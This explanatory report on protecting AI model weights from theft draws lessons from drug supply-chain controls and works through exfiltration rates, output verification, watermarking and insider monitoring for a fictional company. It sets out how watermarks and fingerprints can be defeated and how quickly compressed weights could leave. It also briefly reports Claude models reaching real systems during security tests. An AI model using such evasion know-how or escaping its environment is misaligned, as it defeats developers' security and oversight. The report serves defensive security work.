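The evidence for large models is thinner. In a second experiment, the team shrank a model with 7 billion weights about tenfold and did much less work to restore it. The restored model scored 48.5% on the same test, where guessing would score about 25%. The higher estimates come from measuring how closely the shrunken weights matched the originals in bigger models, without testing the models' answers. A developer should still plan for 16-fold compression, because a thief has time to improve the method and even a poor copy of a frontier model may be worth having.

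Two formulas show what this does to Larkfield:

days needed = file size ÷ (responses per day × share the thief can use)

chance of staying unseen = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

The second comes from Brown and colleagues, who assume that the chance of detection is the same every day. The table below is illustrative. It combines the 0.5% from the verification paper with the 16-fold reduction from the compression paper, and nobody has tested the two together. The daily chances of detection are invented, and they cover everything else that might expose the thief, such as an alert colleague or an odd log entry.

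| Situation | Time needed | Chance unseen at 1% a day | At 5% a day | At 15% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, no verification | 1 day | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| Full file, with verification | 200 days | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| File 16 times smaller, no verification | 1.5 hours | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| File 16 times smaller, with verification | 12.5 days | 88% | 53% | 13% |

If Larkfield has a 1% chance of detecting the thief each day, verification alone cuts his chance of staying unseen from 99% to 13%, but the smaller file raises it to 88%. Larkfield's daily chance of detecting him would have to be about fifteen times as high to bring that back to 13%. Without verification, however, he could take the smaller file out in 90 minutes, before anyone had time to react.

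Larkfield's file may shrink less than the table assumes, because Brown and colleagues started from weights stored at two bytes each. If Larkfield already stores its weights at one byte each, the same method would make the file only 8 times smaller. The theft would then take 25 days, with a 78% chance of going undetected.

Assuming a constant daily chance of detection probably overstates the thief's risk in a long theft. Suppose that in half of all break-ins the security team has a 2% chance of noticing each day, and in the other half it is looking in the wrong place and has no chance. The average is still 1% a day, but the thief's chance of staying unseen for 200 days is about 51%, compared with 13% if the daily chance were 1% in every break-in. A team that has found nothing for six months therefore can't assume that no theft is under way.

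The amount of traffic matters as much as the percentage. Cankaya and colleagues calculated a worst case in which a thief controls all 200,000 chips in a cluster, each writing 2,000 tokens a second. Even with verification, he could send out 1 TB in less than three days. The check is no weaker there than at Larkfield, but the cluster writes about 35 trillion tokens a day, well over a hundred times as many, so half a per cent of its output is a lot of data.

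Larkfield can make a theft take longer by running its two public sites as separate systems with separate administrators. A thief who controls only the cloud region has 300 GB of responses a day to work with, and would need about 670 days to take the full file and 42 days to take the smaller one.

### Recomputing responses exactly

The remaining 0.5% exists because the check must allow for rounding differences. A chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. If it keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Running a model involves an enormous number of these additions, and their order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once.

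*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that these differences are mostly predictable. With the same type of chip, software versions, number format and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together), the results matched to the last bit. The exception was certain software for models with compressed weights, where the order of addition really is random. Nearly all of these conditions stay fixed while a service runs. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one extra number for each step of the calculation.

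A verification server with this information could re-run a response and check for an exact match, so any difference would be evidence of tampering or a fault. It might not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia chip, though he checked a complete pass through only one model, with 4 billion weights. Other engineers have rewritten the software so that batch size doesn't affect the results, which reduced speed by about 20% in one case. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a much smaller slowdown for its own version.

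Exact matching would remove most of the room a thief has to hide data in the responses and make the 16-fold reduction matter much less. The log would still need to be trustworthy, because a thief who can log a false response will log one that matches.

### A gateway on the cable

Cankaya and colleagues also designed a device to produce such a log. They intended it for treaties under which one country would check that another was not secretly running forbidden AI work in a data centre. The device would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, overwrite the parts of each message's addressing information that a sender could otherwise choose freely, and release messages on a fixed schedule.

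It would also hash each message's contents and pass only the hash to the inspector, while the data centre's owner kept the messages. The inspector could later pick any hash and require the owner to send the matching message to a secure facility, which would re-run it. Neither side would have to trust a chip supplied by the other, because optical splitters on the cables would let each side watch what the other's equipment sent.

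Like DEA's Form 222, the arrangement leaves each side with a record of the same transfer. It could suit Larkfield and its cloud provider, which depend on each other but don't fully trust each other. So far it exists only as a design and a software simulation. Its inventors expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they want security specialists to try to defeat it.

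### Larkfield's outbound account

Larkfield draws up its first daily account. The figures are invented, and they leave out the extra data that packages each piece of text for sending. That data can be much larger than the text itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it adds about 200 bytes per token when a service sends a response one token at a time.

| Site | Daily limit | Data that left | Responses to users | Other approved traffic | Unexplained |
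|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre 1 | 10 GB | 7 GB | None | 7 GB | None |
| Data centre 2 | 800 GB | 724 GB | 700 GB | 22 GB | 2 GB |
| Cloud region | 400 GB | 347 GB | 300 GB | 12 GB | 35 GB |
| Government machine room | Set by the customer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The 35 GB at the cloud region turns out to be performance data that the provider's monitoring software sends to another company. Nobody had told Larkfield about it. A thief using that path could have moved the full file in 29 days or the smaller one in less than two days. Larkfield asks the provider to keep the data inside the building.

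The 2 GB at data centre 2 is only 0.3% of the site's traffic and easy to ignore, but at that rate the smaller file would take 31 days to leave. Larkfield adds up the unexplained traffic from day to day, as a careful pharmacy does with missing tablets, and investigates if the total keeps growing.

### Routes that the account misses

The account covers only the paths Larkfield knows about. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Larkfield's test systems could also contain an outbound path that nobody knows about, which would have no limit or meter.

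Weights can also leave by routes other than the responses, such as developers' tools and backup systems, which Rinberg and colleagues name. A thief who takes an encrypted backup then needs only the key. Because a key is only a few dozen bytes long, it would pass under any upload limit and could leak through even the slowest channel, which is another reason to keep keys inside chips. The account would not reveal distillation either, because the customer receives only genuine responses.

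If Larkfield starts to offer pictures, speech or video, its outgoing traffic will grow many times over, and it will need a new way to check that content because the current method was built for text. Larkfield cannot measure anything at the government customer's disconnected site, so the customer would have to keep its own account of outgoing data. That account would not include data that an employee carried out on a drive.

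## Marking each copy so that a leak can be traced

If Larkfield's weights appeared on a message board, the company could not tell which of its four sites had lost them, because the copies at all four are identical. Drug manufacturers used to have the same problem with bottles of medicine. US law now requires them to print a different number on every bottle, a practice called serialization.

### The barcode and the record of sale

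The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 covers most prescription medicines, including many that are not controlled substances. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires manufacturers to put a two-dimensional barcode on every package, which means the smallest unit they sell to a pharmacy, such as a bottle of 100 tablets. According to the definitions in the U.S. Code, the barcode holds four pieces of data:

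- the National Drug Code, which identifies the medicine and the pack size
- a serial number of up to 20 characters, which no other package of that product has
- the lot number, which identifies the manufacturing batch
- the expiry date

Each time a company sells the package to another company, it must send the buyer an electronic record. The record lists the medicine's name, strength and lot number, the number of containers, the date, and the names and addresses of buyer and seller. Since November 2023 the law has also required the package's own code, although regulators delayed enforcement. The seller also declares that it is authorised to trade, that it bought the package from an authorised company and that it did not knowingly ship a suspect product.

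Sellers once also had to pass on the names of all earlier owners. That requirement ended when package-level records began, so each company now holds records only of its own purchases and sales, and an investigator has to trace a package from one company to the next.

Suppose a pharmacist receives 50 bottles of oxycodone and thinks the labels look wrong. The law sets out what happens next:

1. She sets the bottles aside from the stock she sells.
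2. She checks the codes on at least three bottles or 10% of them, whichever is more, so here she checks five. If she asks the manufacturer whether it issued those codes, it has 24 hours to answer.
3. She examines the records that came with the delivery. Officials can demand the matching records from each earlier owner, back to the manufacturer, normally within 24 hours.
4. If the bottles turn out to be counterfeit or stolen, she removes them from the supply chain, keeps a sample, and within 24 hours tells FDA and any company she traded with that may have received some.

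Checking serial numbers with the manufacturer catches a forger who made them up, because the manufacturer will reply that it never issued them. But if a thief stole genuine bottles from a warehouse, the manufacturer will confirm every number, and the theft can be detected only from the sales records, which will show no sale to the thief.

The Act targets packages that do not belong in the lawful chain, mainly counterfeit, stolen and diverted ones. It does not count filling a prescription as a transaction. When the pharmacist opens a bottle of 100 tablets and puts 30 in a patient's vial, the vial has no serial number and the tracing ends. Serialization therefore cannot detect a technician who takes tablets from an open bottle or a patient who gives away leftovers. It would not have stopped the pill mills either, because their bottles were genuine.

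### Fourteen years of deadlines

Congress gave the industry ten years to prepare for electronic tracing of individual packages, and FDA then postponed enforcement several times. *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline* (Eglovitch, 2025) lists a one-year reprieve in August 2023 and later extensions that ended in 2025, on 27 May for manufacturers, 27 August for distributors and 27 November for larger pharmacies. Under FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, small pharmacies have until 27 November 2027, fourteen years after the law passed. A pharmacy counts as small if the company that owns it has at most 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians.

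The exempt small pharmacies must still trade only with authorised companies and buy only packages that carry a code, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. In April 2026 FDA sent a warning letter to a business called Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which had handled products without the code and could not show that all its suppliers were authorised.

The data that companies exchange have probably improved quickly. In July 2024 a trade body for pharmacy chains told FDA that only 25% to 50% of manufacturers were sending distributors complete and accurate data, according to RAPS (2024), a news service for regulatory staff. An official at the distributors' trade body, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), told Pharmaceutical Commerce (2025) that about 75% of manufacturers' data had been accurate in autumn 2024. HDA (2025) announced that by early June 2025 the median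 distributor in its survey of members was exchanging accurate data for 98.5% of items. These figures measure slightly different things, and the pharmacy chains were asking for more time when they gave theirs.

Small error rates still produce a lot of work. Drug Topics' *Navigating the DSCSA Road Throughout 2026* (2026) puts American traffic at more than 5 billion products a year, so an error rate of 0.05% would leave 2.5 million products a year to sort out. At 1.5%, the error rate HDA's median distributor still had, there would be 75 million. These numbers don't measure how many counterfeit or stolen packages the system has caught.

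### Millions of alerts in Europe

The European Union has run a simpler system since February 2019. Manufacturers load each pack's serial number into a shared database, and the pharmacy scans the pack when it dispenses it. The database then retires the number, so a second pack with the same number sets off an alert. Wholesalers check only some packs. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) acknowledges that the database was not designed to show where a pack is.

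The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), a non-profit, runs the central database. Queirós, in *EMVO and EMVS Update*, reports an alert rate of 0.08% for December 2025, less than half the January 2023 rate, and about 14 billion transactions a year. Mjaanes (2025), in *European Medicines Verification Organisation*, counts 10 billion packs a year. The December 2025 rate would mean about 8 million alerts a year if it applies to packs, or 11 million if it applies to transactions.

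Nearly all of the alerts are false. The Commission's report counts 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines between 2019 and mid-2024 among medicines authorised centrally by the EU. Even if each case had set off a thousand alerts, more than 99.9% of all alerts would have come from something else. The usual causes are wrong data from manufacturers, badly configured scanners and pharmacies that check out the same pack twice.

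According to RAPS, EMVO said in 2019 that false alerts would have to fall at least 100-fold before governments could credibly start enforcing the rules in full. The official target is now a false-alert rate below 0.05%. In March 2024 seven countries still had rates between 0.16% and 1.17%, and six let pharmacists dispense packs that had raised an alert.

False alerts also make people stop scanning. Some pharmacists admitted that they gave packs to patients without scanning them out of the database, because the alerts held up their work and annoyed customers. In September 2023, 26% of the packs that pharmacies dispensed stayed in the database, and by December 2025 the share was still about 10%. The serial numbers of those packs remain valid, so a forger could reuse them.

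### Copied numbers and forged papers

In October 2023, the EU's medicines regulator warned that fake pens of the diabetes medicine Ozempic had reached wholesalers in the EU and Britain (EMA 2023). The forgers had copied batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. When someone scanned the fakes, a database of serial numbers showed the copied numbers as inactive, which alerted the wholesalers.

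MHRA's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023) reports that two British wholesalers had received the fakes from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany, and that the British authorities recalled all of them before any reached a patient in the UK. The danger was serious because suspected batches contained a type of insulin instead of semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, according to laboratory tests reported in EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*.

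Serial numbers could not protect people who bought outside the legal supply chain. *Warning of counterfeit Ozempic®* (2023), from the Austrian regulator BASG, reported that several patients had used fakes and reminded the public that pharmacies and certain doctors were the only legal source. If the forgers had copied serial numbers from genuine packs that were still unsold, the fakes would have passed a scan, and the alert would probably have come only later, when the genuine packs were scanned.

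American forgers have faked the paperwork instead. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2022, the drug company Gilead Sciences accused distributors of selling more than 85,000 bottles of its HIV medicines with false records of earlier sales. Some bottles contained an antipsychotic. The papers appeared to show an unbroken chain of sales back to the manufacturer, so a pharmacist could have discovered the fraud only by asking a company named in them whether the sale had happened. Package-level records make that question easier to ask, because the pharmacist can now ask about a particular bottle.

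### A mark inside the weights

A drug's serial number is on the packaging, so a thief can remove it by tipping the tablets into a bag. A label attached to a file of weights would be just as easy to remove. Larkfield needs a forensic watermark, a mark hidden in the weights themselves that differs from copy to copy and so shows where a leaked copy came from. A watermark can only help identify the source after a theft, although it may deter an employee who knows about it.

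Brown and colleagues, whose work suggested that compression could speed up theft, also tested a watermark. The watermark is a message of 128 bits (ones and zeros), enough to record the exact time and the data centre or server where the copy was. Their software adds spare bits so that a reader can recover the message even after misreading some of it. It then spreads the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model, changing each weight very slightly. Only someone with the secret list of those weights can read the message.

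The size of each change is:

change per weight = 6σ ÷ √R

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights in the layer, which measures how much they vary, and R is the number of weights chosen. If R is one million, each change is only 0.6% of σ. Roughly, the owner reads a bit by flipping the signs of some of the million weights according to the secret list, then adding them all up. The ordinary values mostly cancel out, typically leaving a remainder of about 1,000σ. The changes all have the same sign after the flips, so they add up to 6,000σ, which is easy to distinguish from that remainder.

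A thief may train the stolen model further, which changes the weights and could damage the mark. Brown and colleagues therefore calculated the direction in which a sample of training text would push the layer's weights, and removed the part of the mark that lay along it. They then trained the marked model on 1.2 million more tokens. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were read incorrectly, and the redundant bits were enough to recover the message without errors. Writing the mark took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia chip once the weights and data were loaded.

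The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and they marked only one layer, assuming that others would behave similarly. The extra training was also light. Their own method of restoring a compressed model used more than 800 times as many tokens, a billion in total, so it is unclear whether the mark would survive if a thief compressed the model and then restored it.

### Telling the holders apart

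Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, designed a mark for developers that give copies of one model to many customers. It works on models in which a router picks a few of many small networks, called experts, to process each token. Each customer gets a 16-character code, and each character can have one of four values. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes just once, with one set for each value in each position, then merges the 16 that match a customer's code into that customer's copy.

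Each character of the code has its own secret trigger, a string that no ordinary user would type. When the owner enters a trigger, the router sends the text to a particular expert, and the choice of expert identifies the character. The owner can also find the code by examining the weights directly.

Preparing the 64 sets took about one to two hours on a single chip for the two models timed. Building a marked copy then took 0.6 seconds for one model and 3.2 seconds for the other. The method identified the right customer out of 10,000 in all ten trials. The largest of the five models tested had about 30 billion weights, so the tests did not cover models as large as frontier models.

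Liu and colleagues also tried to destroy the mark. When they deleted the quarter of the experts that a copy used least, they could recover only 69% to 77% of the code from the router, but reading the weights directly still recovered all of it. Direct reading also worked after they rounded each weight to 3 bits, which ruined some of the models. Brief extra training did not remove the mark either, even when the simulated thief knew the general method and tried to undo it. But they assumed a thief with limited computing power and no access to the unmarked original, which describes a dishonest customer better than an intelligence service.

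Marking a model reduces its quality somewhat. Across tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading, the marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average. One model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 67.4% to 62.7%. Liu and colleagues call the overall loss negligible, but a developer that competes on benchmark scores may disagree.

### When several holders pool their copies

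Two dishonest customers can compare their copies, and any difference between the files comes from the marks because the underlying model is the same. Customers can also average their copies, which leaves the model working but reduces each mark to 1/*n* of its strength when *n* copies are averaged. A mark six times as strong as the background would be only 1.5 times as strong after four customers averaged their copies, and very hard to read after twenty did. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several parties train together, also argues that the standard method of marking each recipient's copy separately is inherently vulnerable to recipients who combine their copies.

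Liu and colleagues deal with this by choosing codes so that a mixture can still be traced to the customers who contributed to it. If three customers have the values 2, 2 and 0 in the first position, the averaged file will look two-thirds like a 2 and one-third like a 0 there. The owner then searches for a group of customers whose codes would produce the proportions found in all 16 positions.

With more customers, more groups fit the same evidence, and the method identifies nobody when more than one group fits. The standard code let the owner identify every member of pools of up to 20 among 100 customers, but only up to five among 10,000. Longer codes raised these limits.

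### Larkfield marks its copies

Larkfield has only four sites, so its custodians are easy to tell apart. It writes a mark into the stored copy at each site that identifies the site and the model version. At the three sites whose machines it controls or can check, the software adds a second mark as each machine loads the weights into memory, recording the machine and the time.

| Site | Mark in the stored copy | Mark added at start-up | Named people with access |
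|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre 1 | Site and version | Machine and time | 12 |
| Data centre 2 | Site and version | Machine and time | 8 |
| Cloud region | Site and version | Machine and time | 6 |
| Government machine room | Site and version | None | 5 |

The company keeps the site's mark even though the start-up mark is more precise, because a thief who controlled 20 machines at data centre 2 could average their weights and blur the 20 different start-up marks. Averaging would not weaken the site's mark, which is the same on all 20.

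Marking affects Larkfield's other controls. The four stored files now have four different hashes, and the search for stray copies has to look for all of them. Before re-running a response, the verification server also has to add the same marks as the machine that produced it, because even slightly different weights can change the result. Each mark takes 0.1 seconds to add, so the extra work is small.

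The secret list needs protection too, because anyone who has it can subtract Larkfield's mark from a stolen copy, or add the government customer's mark to throw suspicion on the wrong people, much as the Ozempic forgers used real serial numbers. Larkfield gives the list to a small team that has no access to the weights. It also deletes the unmarked file, since a stolen copy of that file would have no mark to trace. The company can rebuild the file, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the mark from any stored copy.

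Seven months later, a file that behaves like Larkfield's model appears on a message board. The investigation goes like this:

1. Larkfield downloads the file and compares it with its own weights, which confirms that the model is genuine.
2. The team with the secret list reads the site mark, which points to the cloud region, and the start-up mark, which gives machine 41 at 02:10 on 3 March.
3. The key server's log shows that it released a key to machine 41 at that time, for an approved start-up.
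4. The cloud provider's records show that machine 41 ran for nine days before its next restart, and that two of the six named people logged in to it as administrators during those days.

Somebody had read the weights from the memory of a running machine, a kind of theft that the monthly register could not show. The mark cut the list of suspects from 31 people to two, but it identifies a machine rather than a person. One of the two was on holiday that week, so an intruder may have used that person's account. If Larkfield had restarted its machines every day, the mark would have narrowed the time of the theft to one day instead of nine.

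By then thousands of strangers have the file, and Larkfield can only close the route the thief used.

A leak from the government customer would be harder to investigate. The customer runs its own machines, so Larkfield can only mark the file before handing it over, and every copy the customer makes will carry the same mark. A leaked copy would point to the machine room and its five named people, and any further evidence would have to come from the customer. Larkfield writes a new mark with each update, so the mark would at least show which version leaked and when Larkfield delivered it.

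All of this depends on Larkfield obtaining the stolen file. If a thief keeps the weights and sells access to the model, Larkfield can only send it questions. Liu and colleagues tried this with 128 questions per copy and recovered the full code from 234 of 240 copies using only the text of the answers. But a hostile host can interfere with both questions and answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on ten methods of identifying a model by its answers. The attacks defeated between 65% and 100% of the checks, with little harm to the service for ordinary users. One attack filters out unnatural-looking prompts, which might block some of the secret triggers that Liu and colleagues suggest, such as odd runs of punctuation.

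## Spotting unusual orders and misuse by staff

Larkfield traced its leak only after thousands of strangers had the weights. To stop a theft earlier, the company has to notice odd behaviour by people and organisations it has already approved. Drug suppliers are legally required to watch their customers for such behaviour, and hospitals watch their own staff.

### The duty to question an order

A manufacturer or distributor of controlled drugs must run a system for finding suspicious orders and must report them to DEA. Under federal law, these include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Suppose a pharmacy buys 2,000 oxycodone tablets every Monday. An order for 10,000 would be unusual in size, four orders in a week would be unusual in frequency, and a sudden switch to only the strongest tablets would break the pattern. A supplier that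 judges an order suspicious must not fill it.

The DEA leaves each supplier to decide what counts as unusual. *Cardinal Health's Controlled Substance Monitoring Program (CSMP) Overview* (Lindahl and Watson, 2024) describes how one large distributor does this. Before accepting a pharmacy, Cardinal reviews 90 days of everything the pharmacy has dispensed, looks into its main prescribers and interviews the pharmacist in charge. It then sets a ceiling for each family of drugs, with separate ceilings for some riskier products. Cardinal automatically cancels any order that would take the pharmacy over a ceiling. It reports the order, though it does not necessarily suspect diversion, and its staff decide whether to investigate further.

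Under a 2022 legal settlement that Cardinal and its two largest rivals reached with most US states, Cardinal may not tell a pharmacy its order limits or warn the pharmacy when it is close to one. Cardinal doesn't disclose the date when the count restarts. A dishonest pharmacist who knew these things could order just below the limit. The settlement also bars Cardinal's sales staff from setting or adjusting the limits.

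A ceiling based only on a customer's past purchases would rise with them, as the oxycodone quota did. The supplier therefore needs a comparison the customer cannot influence, such as the purchases of similar pharmacies.

A supplier can also set its limits so high that they catch almost nothing. Investors who sued the directors of AmerisourceBergen, now called Cencora, alleged that the company had changed its criteria until it flagged fewer than 0.1% of orders, according to their law firm, BLB&G. The directors agreed in 2025 to settle for more than $111 million (Bloomberg Law, *Cencora Directors Reach $111 Million Deal on Opioid Claims*, 2025).

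### Reports that nobody could find

DEA should have been able to see what individual suppliers missed, because it received both their suspicious order reports and their sales data. In 2008 it created a central database for the reports. By August 2017 about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report suspicious orders, but DOJ OIG found reports from only eight of them in the database. All eight had signed agreements with DEA, after breaking its rules, that required them to report to headquarters.

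Everyone else sent reports to DEA's local field offices, as regulations required, and DEA had no procedure for passing those reports on. When the inspector general's staff asked several field offices for the reports, employees could not find them and didn't know they had to keep them. Field staff could not open the central database, which one manager called a "joke", until 2017.

The reports that suppliers did file often contained little information, because the regulations did not require suppliers to explain why an order was suspicious. A report that a pharmacy ordered 10,000 tablets is much more useful if it also shows that similar pharmacies order 2,000.

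ARCOS, the sales database, was more complete but slow. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so investigators could not analyse all of the 2017 data until some time in 2018. A pill mill that opened in January 2018 might not have shown up in DEA's analysis until 2019. ARCOS also left out several opioids, including tramadol, and all benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes alprazolam and diazepam. Drug users often take these sedatives with opioids, which can stop their breathing, and one DEA official told the inspector general that the agency was "missing the cocktails".

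Congress changed the reporting rule in 2018, and suppliers must now notify both the head of DEA and the local office. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) urged DEA to run algorithms over its data instead of mainly answering requests from investigators. It suggested looking for areas that buy far more than their neighbours, and for companies that delete unusual numbers of transactions or report destroying unusual amounts of a drug. These searches could find problems that no supplier had reported.

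DEA opened a new analysis platform in February 2021 that shows regional trends and outliers in sales of opioids and stimulants, and it added another data system that July. GAO has marked all four of its recommendations as implemented. GAO's published notes describe the new tools but don't include the number of rogue pharmacies found with them. DEA at first proposed to judge its success by the number of leads it generated, and GAO objected that this would measure DEA's activity rather than its results.

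### Seeing a pharmacy's other suppliers

A pharmacy can get around a supplier's limit by buying from several suppliers. Suppose three distributors each allow a pharmacy 8,000 oxycodone tablets a month. If it buys 6,000 from each, it receives 18,000, and none of the three sees anything unusual.

The 2022 settlement addressed this gap. Cardinal, McKesson and AmerisourceBergen agreed with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories to pay for a data clearinghouse, an independent body that pools their sales records. The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) lets the clearinghouse show a distributor the total that a pharmacy orders from all participating suppliers without revealing how much each rival supplied. In the example, each distributor would see 18,000 tablets instead of 6,000.

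The distributors must also tell the clearinghouse within five business days when they drop or turn away a pharmacy over concerns about diversion. If a pharmacy that one distributor has dropped buys only controlled drugs from another, the second distributor must consider dropping it too and record its reasons if it decides not to. The agreement protects a distributor that decides in good faith to keep supplying, so honest companies have less reason to avoid looking at the warnings.

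The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022) scheduled the first phase to start on 1 November 2023 and planned to add more distributors and pharmacies from February 2025. In a later, optional phase, the clearinghouse itself might set ceilings and tell distributors which orders to hold. The three companies committed $39 million over ten years. It is unclear how much of this now works, and McKesson's undated web page, *Controlled Substance Monitoring Program (CSMP)*, still describes the benefits in the future tense.

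Even a working clearinghouse would miss purchases a pharmacy makes from a distributor outside the scheme. The agreement states that its reports may be based on incomplete data.

Order limits also block legitimate orders. State regulators and their guests discussed this problem in September 2025, mainly for buprenorphine, a controlled drug that treats opioid addiction. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy's *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* (2025) says that distributors sometimes reject orders without explanation and that pharmacies are unsure how to request a higher limit. Many pharmacists wrongly believe that the DEA sets the limits.

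Some pharmacies have learned to make their orders look normal. Distributors watch the ratio of controlled drugs to other medicines, so pharmacies, including pill mills, may order extra non-controlled products to lower it. A warning sign becomes less useful once the people it is meant to catch know about it, but keeping it secret makes it harder for honest customers to correct mistakes.

### Watching staff in a hospital

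Hospitals have more detailed data on their staff than distributors have on pharmacies. Nurses take many controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet, a locked machine that records who opened it, when, for which patient and what they removed. The nurse then records the dose given. If she takes a 100-microgram vial of fentanyl and the patient needs 60, she has to dispose of the other 40 while a colleague watches and signs. The hospital can check each removal with a simple sum:

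amount removed = amount given + amount disposed of + amount returned

False entries can make this sum balance too, so software also compares nurses with their peers. If nurses on a ward remove an average of 20 opioid doses a week, with a standard deviation of 5, a nurse who removes 40 is four standard deviations above the average. That nurse may be stealing or may be caring for the patients in the most pain.

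*AI keeps an eye on complex chains of custody*, published by the National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators, describes a drug-monitoring system at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis. The hospital wants its software to use data from patients' records, drug cabinets, the wholesaler and the company that destroys expired drugs. Staff attendance records are especially useful because they can show that a nurse signed for a drug while off duty. Ben Moore, who coordinates the pharmacy's data, warned other hospitals that setting up such a system can take months or years. At first, it usually produces a surge of false alarms, many caused by trivial mismatches, such as two systems measuring the same liquid in different units. St. Jude used cameras to check the riskiest cases.

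In *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, Knight, May and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of software at ten US hospitals. They ran it on 8 to 24 months of past records, covering nearly 28 million drug movements, after hiding the identities of 22 known thieves. The software flagged all 22 earlier than the hospitals had, by a median of 74 days and a mean of 160. That is a large gain, but Knight headed the company that developed the software, and thieves the hospitals had already caught may be easier to detect than others.

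In an earlier test on a smaller sample, the software wrongly marked about 4% of low-risk movements as high-risk. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 movements a week would get around 400 false flags. Investigators can't look into that many, so they have to add up each person's flags and start with the highest totals. That works against staff who steal repeatedly, but not against a single theft of Larkfield's weights.

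### How a witness fails

Hospitals lose more controlled drugs to diversion at disposal than at any other step, according to Julius Bogdan, a data specialist quoted by NADDI. A witness to the disposal can fail in three ordinary ways.

When staff sign as witnesses to drug disposal without watching it, the most common reason is probably routine. A busy nurse asks a colleague to enter her code at the cabinet, and the colleague does so without watching the drug go into the waste container. Nothing bad happens, so the colleague does it again the next day, and within a year the hospital has hundreds of signatures from people who didn't see the disposal. Bogdan recommends disposing of the excess at the cabinet as soon as the nurse removes the drug, when the witness is already there.

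Even a witness who watches a drug being discarded can be fooled. Kwiatkowski, the technician who spread hepatitis C, refilled the syringes he stole with saline. A colleague who saw that clear liquid go down the drain would have signed in good faith, because only a laboratory test could have distinguished it from the drug.

The witness may also be an accomplice, so software can look for pairs who sign together unusually often. On a ward with 20 nurses, each colleague would witness about 5% of a nurse's drug disposals if she chose witnesses at random. If one colleague witnesses 60%, the hospital should ask why, though the two may just always work the same shift.

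### Judging requests for the weights

Larkfield's nearest equivalent of a drug order is a request to load, copy or experiment on the weights. In its first monthly count, the three sites it can monitor had 524 approved machine start-ups, or about 25 per working day, which is few enough for one employee to look at each one. A hospital has too many drug movements to do this, so it needs statistics to decide which ones to check.

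Peer comparison would work badly at Larkfield because the largest group on its access list has 12 people, each with a slightly different job. The company instead compares each request with the work it is meant to support. Its system checks whether the engineer is on duty, whether the schedule contains a task that needs the weights, and whether the machine and model version fit that task. It holds any request that fails until someone reviews it.

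Holding an unusual request matters more than using a sophisticated test to detect it. A hospital that catches a nurse 74 days sooner prevents many thefts, but if Larkfield reviewed its logs once a month, a thief could have finished weeks before the review, since a compressed copy might leave a public site in 90 minutes. Distributors' practice of cancelling an order before it ships therefore suits model weights better than hospitals' practice of analysing past behaviour.

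For SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, RAND's 2024 report recommends a stricter version in which even authorised users cannot read the weights directly. One option is to let researchers run any code on a secure server but limit what each can take out, for example to 1 GB a month. A single researcher would then need 1,000 months to remove Larkfield's 1 TB file, and would still need just over five years if the file were 16 times smaller.

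The limit is weaker if many people have a quota. RAND suggests about 50 accounts. Together, those users or an intruder controlling all their accounts could take out the smaller file in under six weeks. Larkfield gives quotas only to the 12 people at its research site, so the same theft would take all 12 accounts more than five months. It also adds up their usage in case several people's usage rises at once.

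RAND also sets outer limits on the number of people with each kind of access:

- up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a server that limits output
- up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- up to 20 may make copies

Larkfield allows only four people to make copies.

An insider programme looks for risks that logs don't record, such as debts, grudges or threats from a foreign government. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of theft, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only thieves who were caught, and in most of those cases nobody was recorded as noticing anything, but it is still a good reason to give staff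 a simple, confidential way to report concerns.

These programmes also generate false alarms. If Larkfield's checks wrongly flagged each of its 31 named people on 2% of working days, they would raise about 13 false alarms in a month of 21 working days, which two people could investigate discreetly. At the same rate, a company that gave 1,000 employees access would get 420, and its investigators would probably start closing cases without investigating them.

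### Two signatures and a random draw

RAND recommends two-person approval for changes to any code that affects the security of the weights, with no way for anyone to bypass the rule, for instance by using a command that forces a change through or by editing the files directly. Anthropic already lists two-person approval among its controls. RAND also recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each deliberate copy of the weights.

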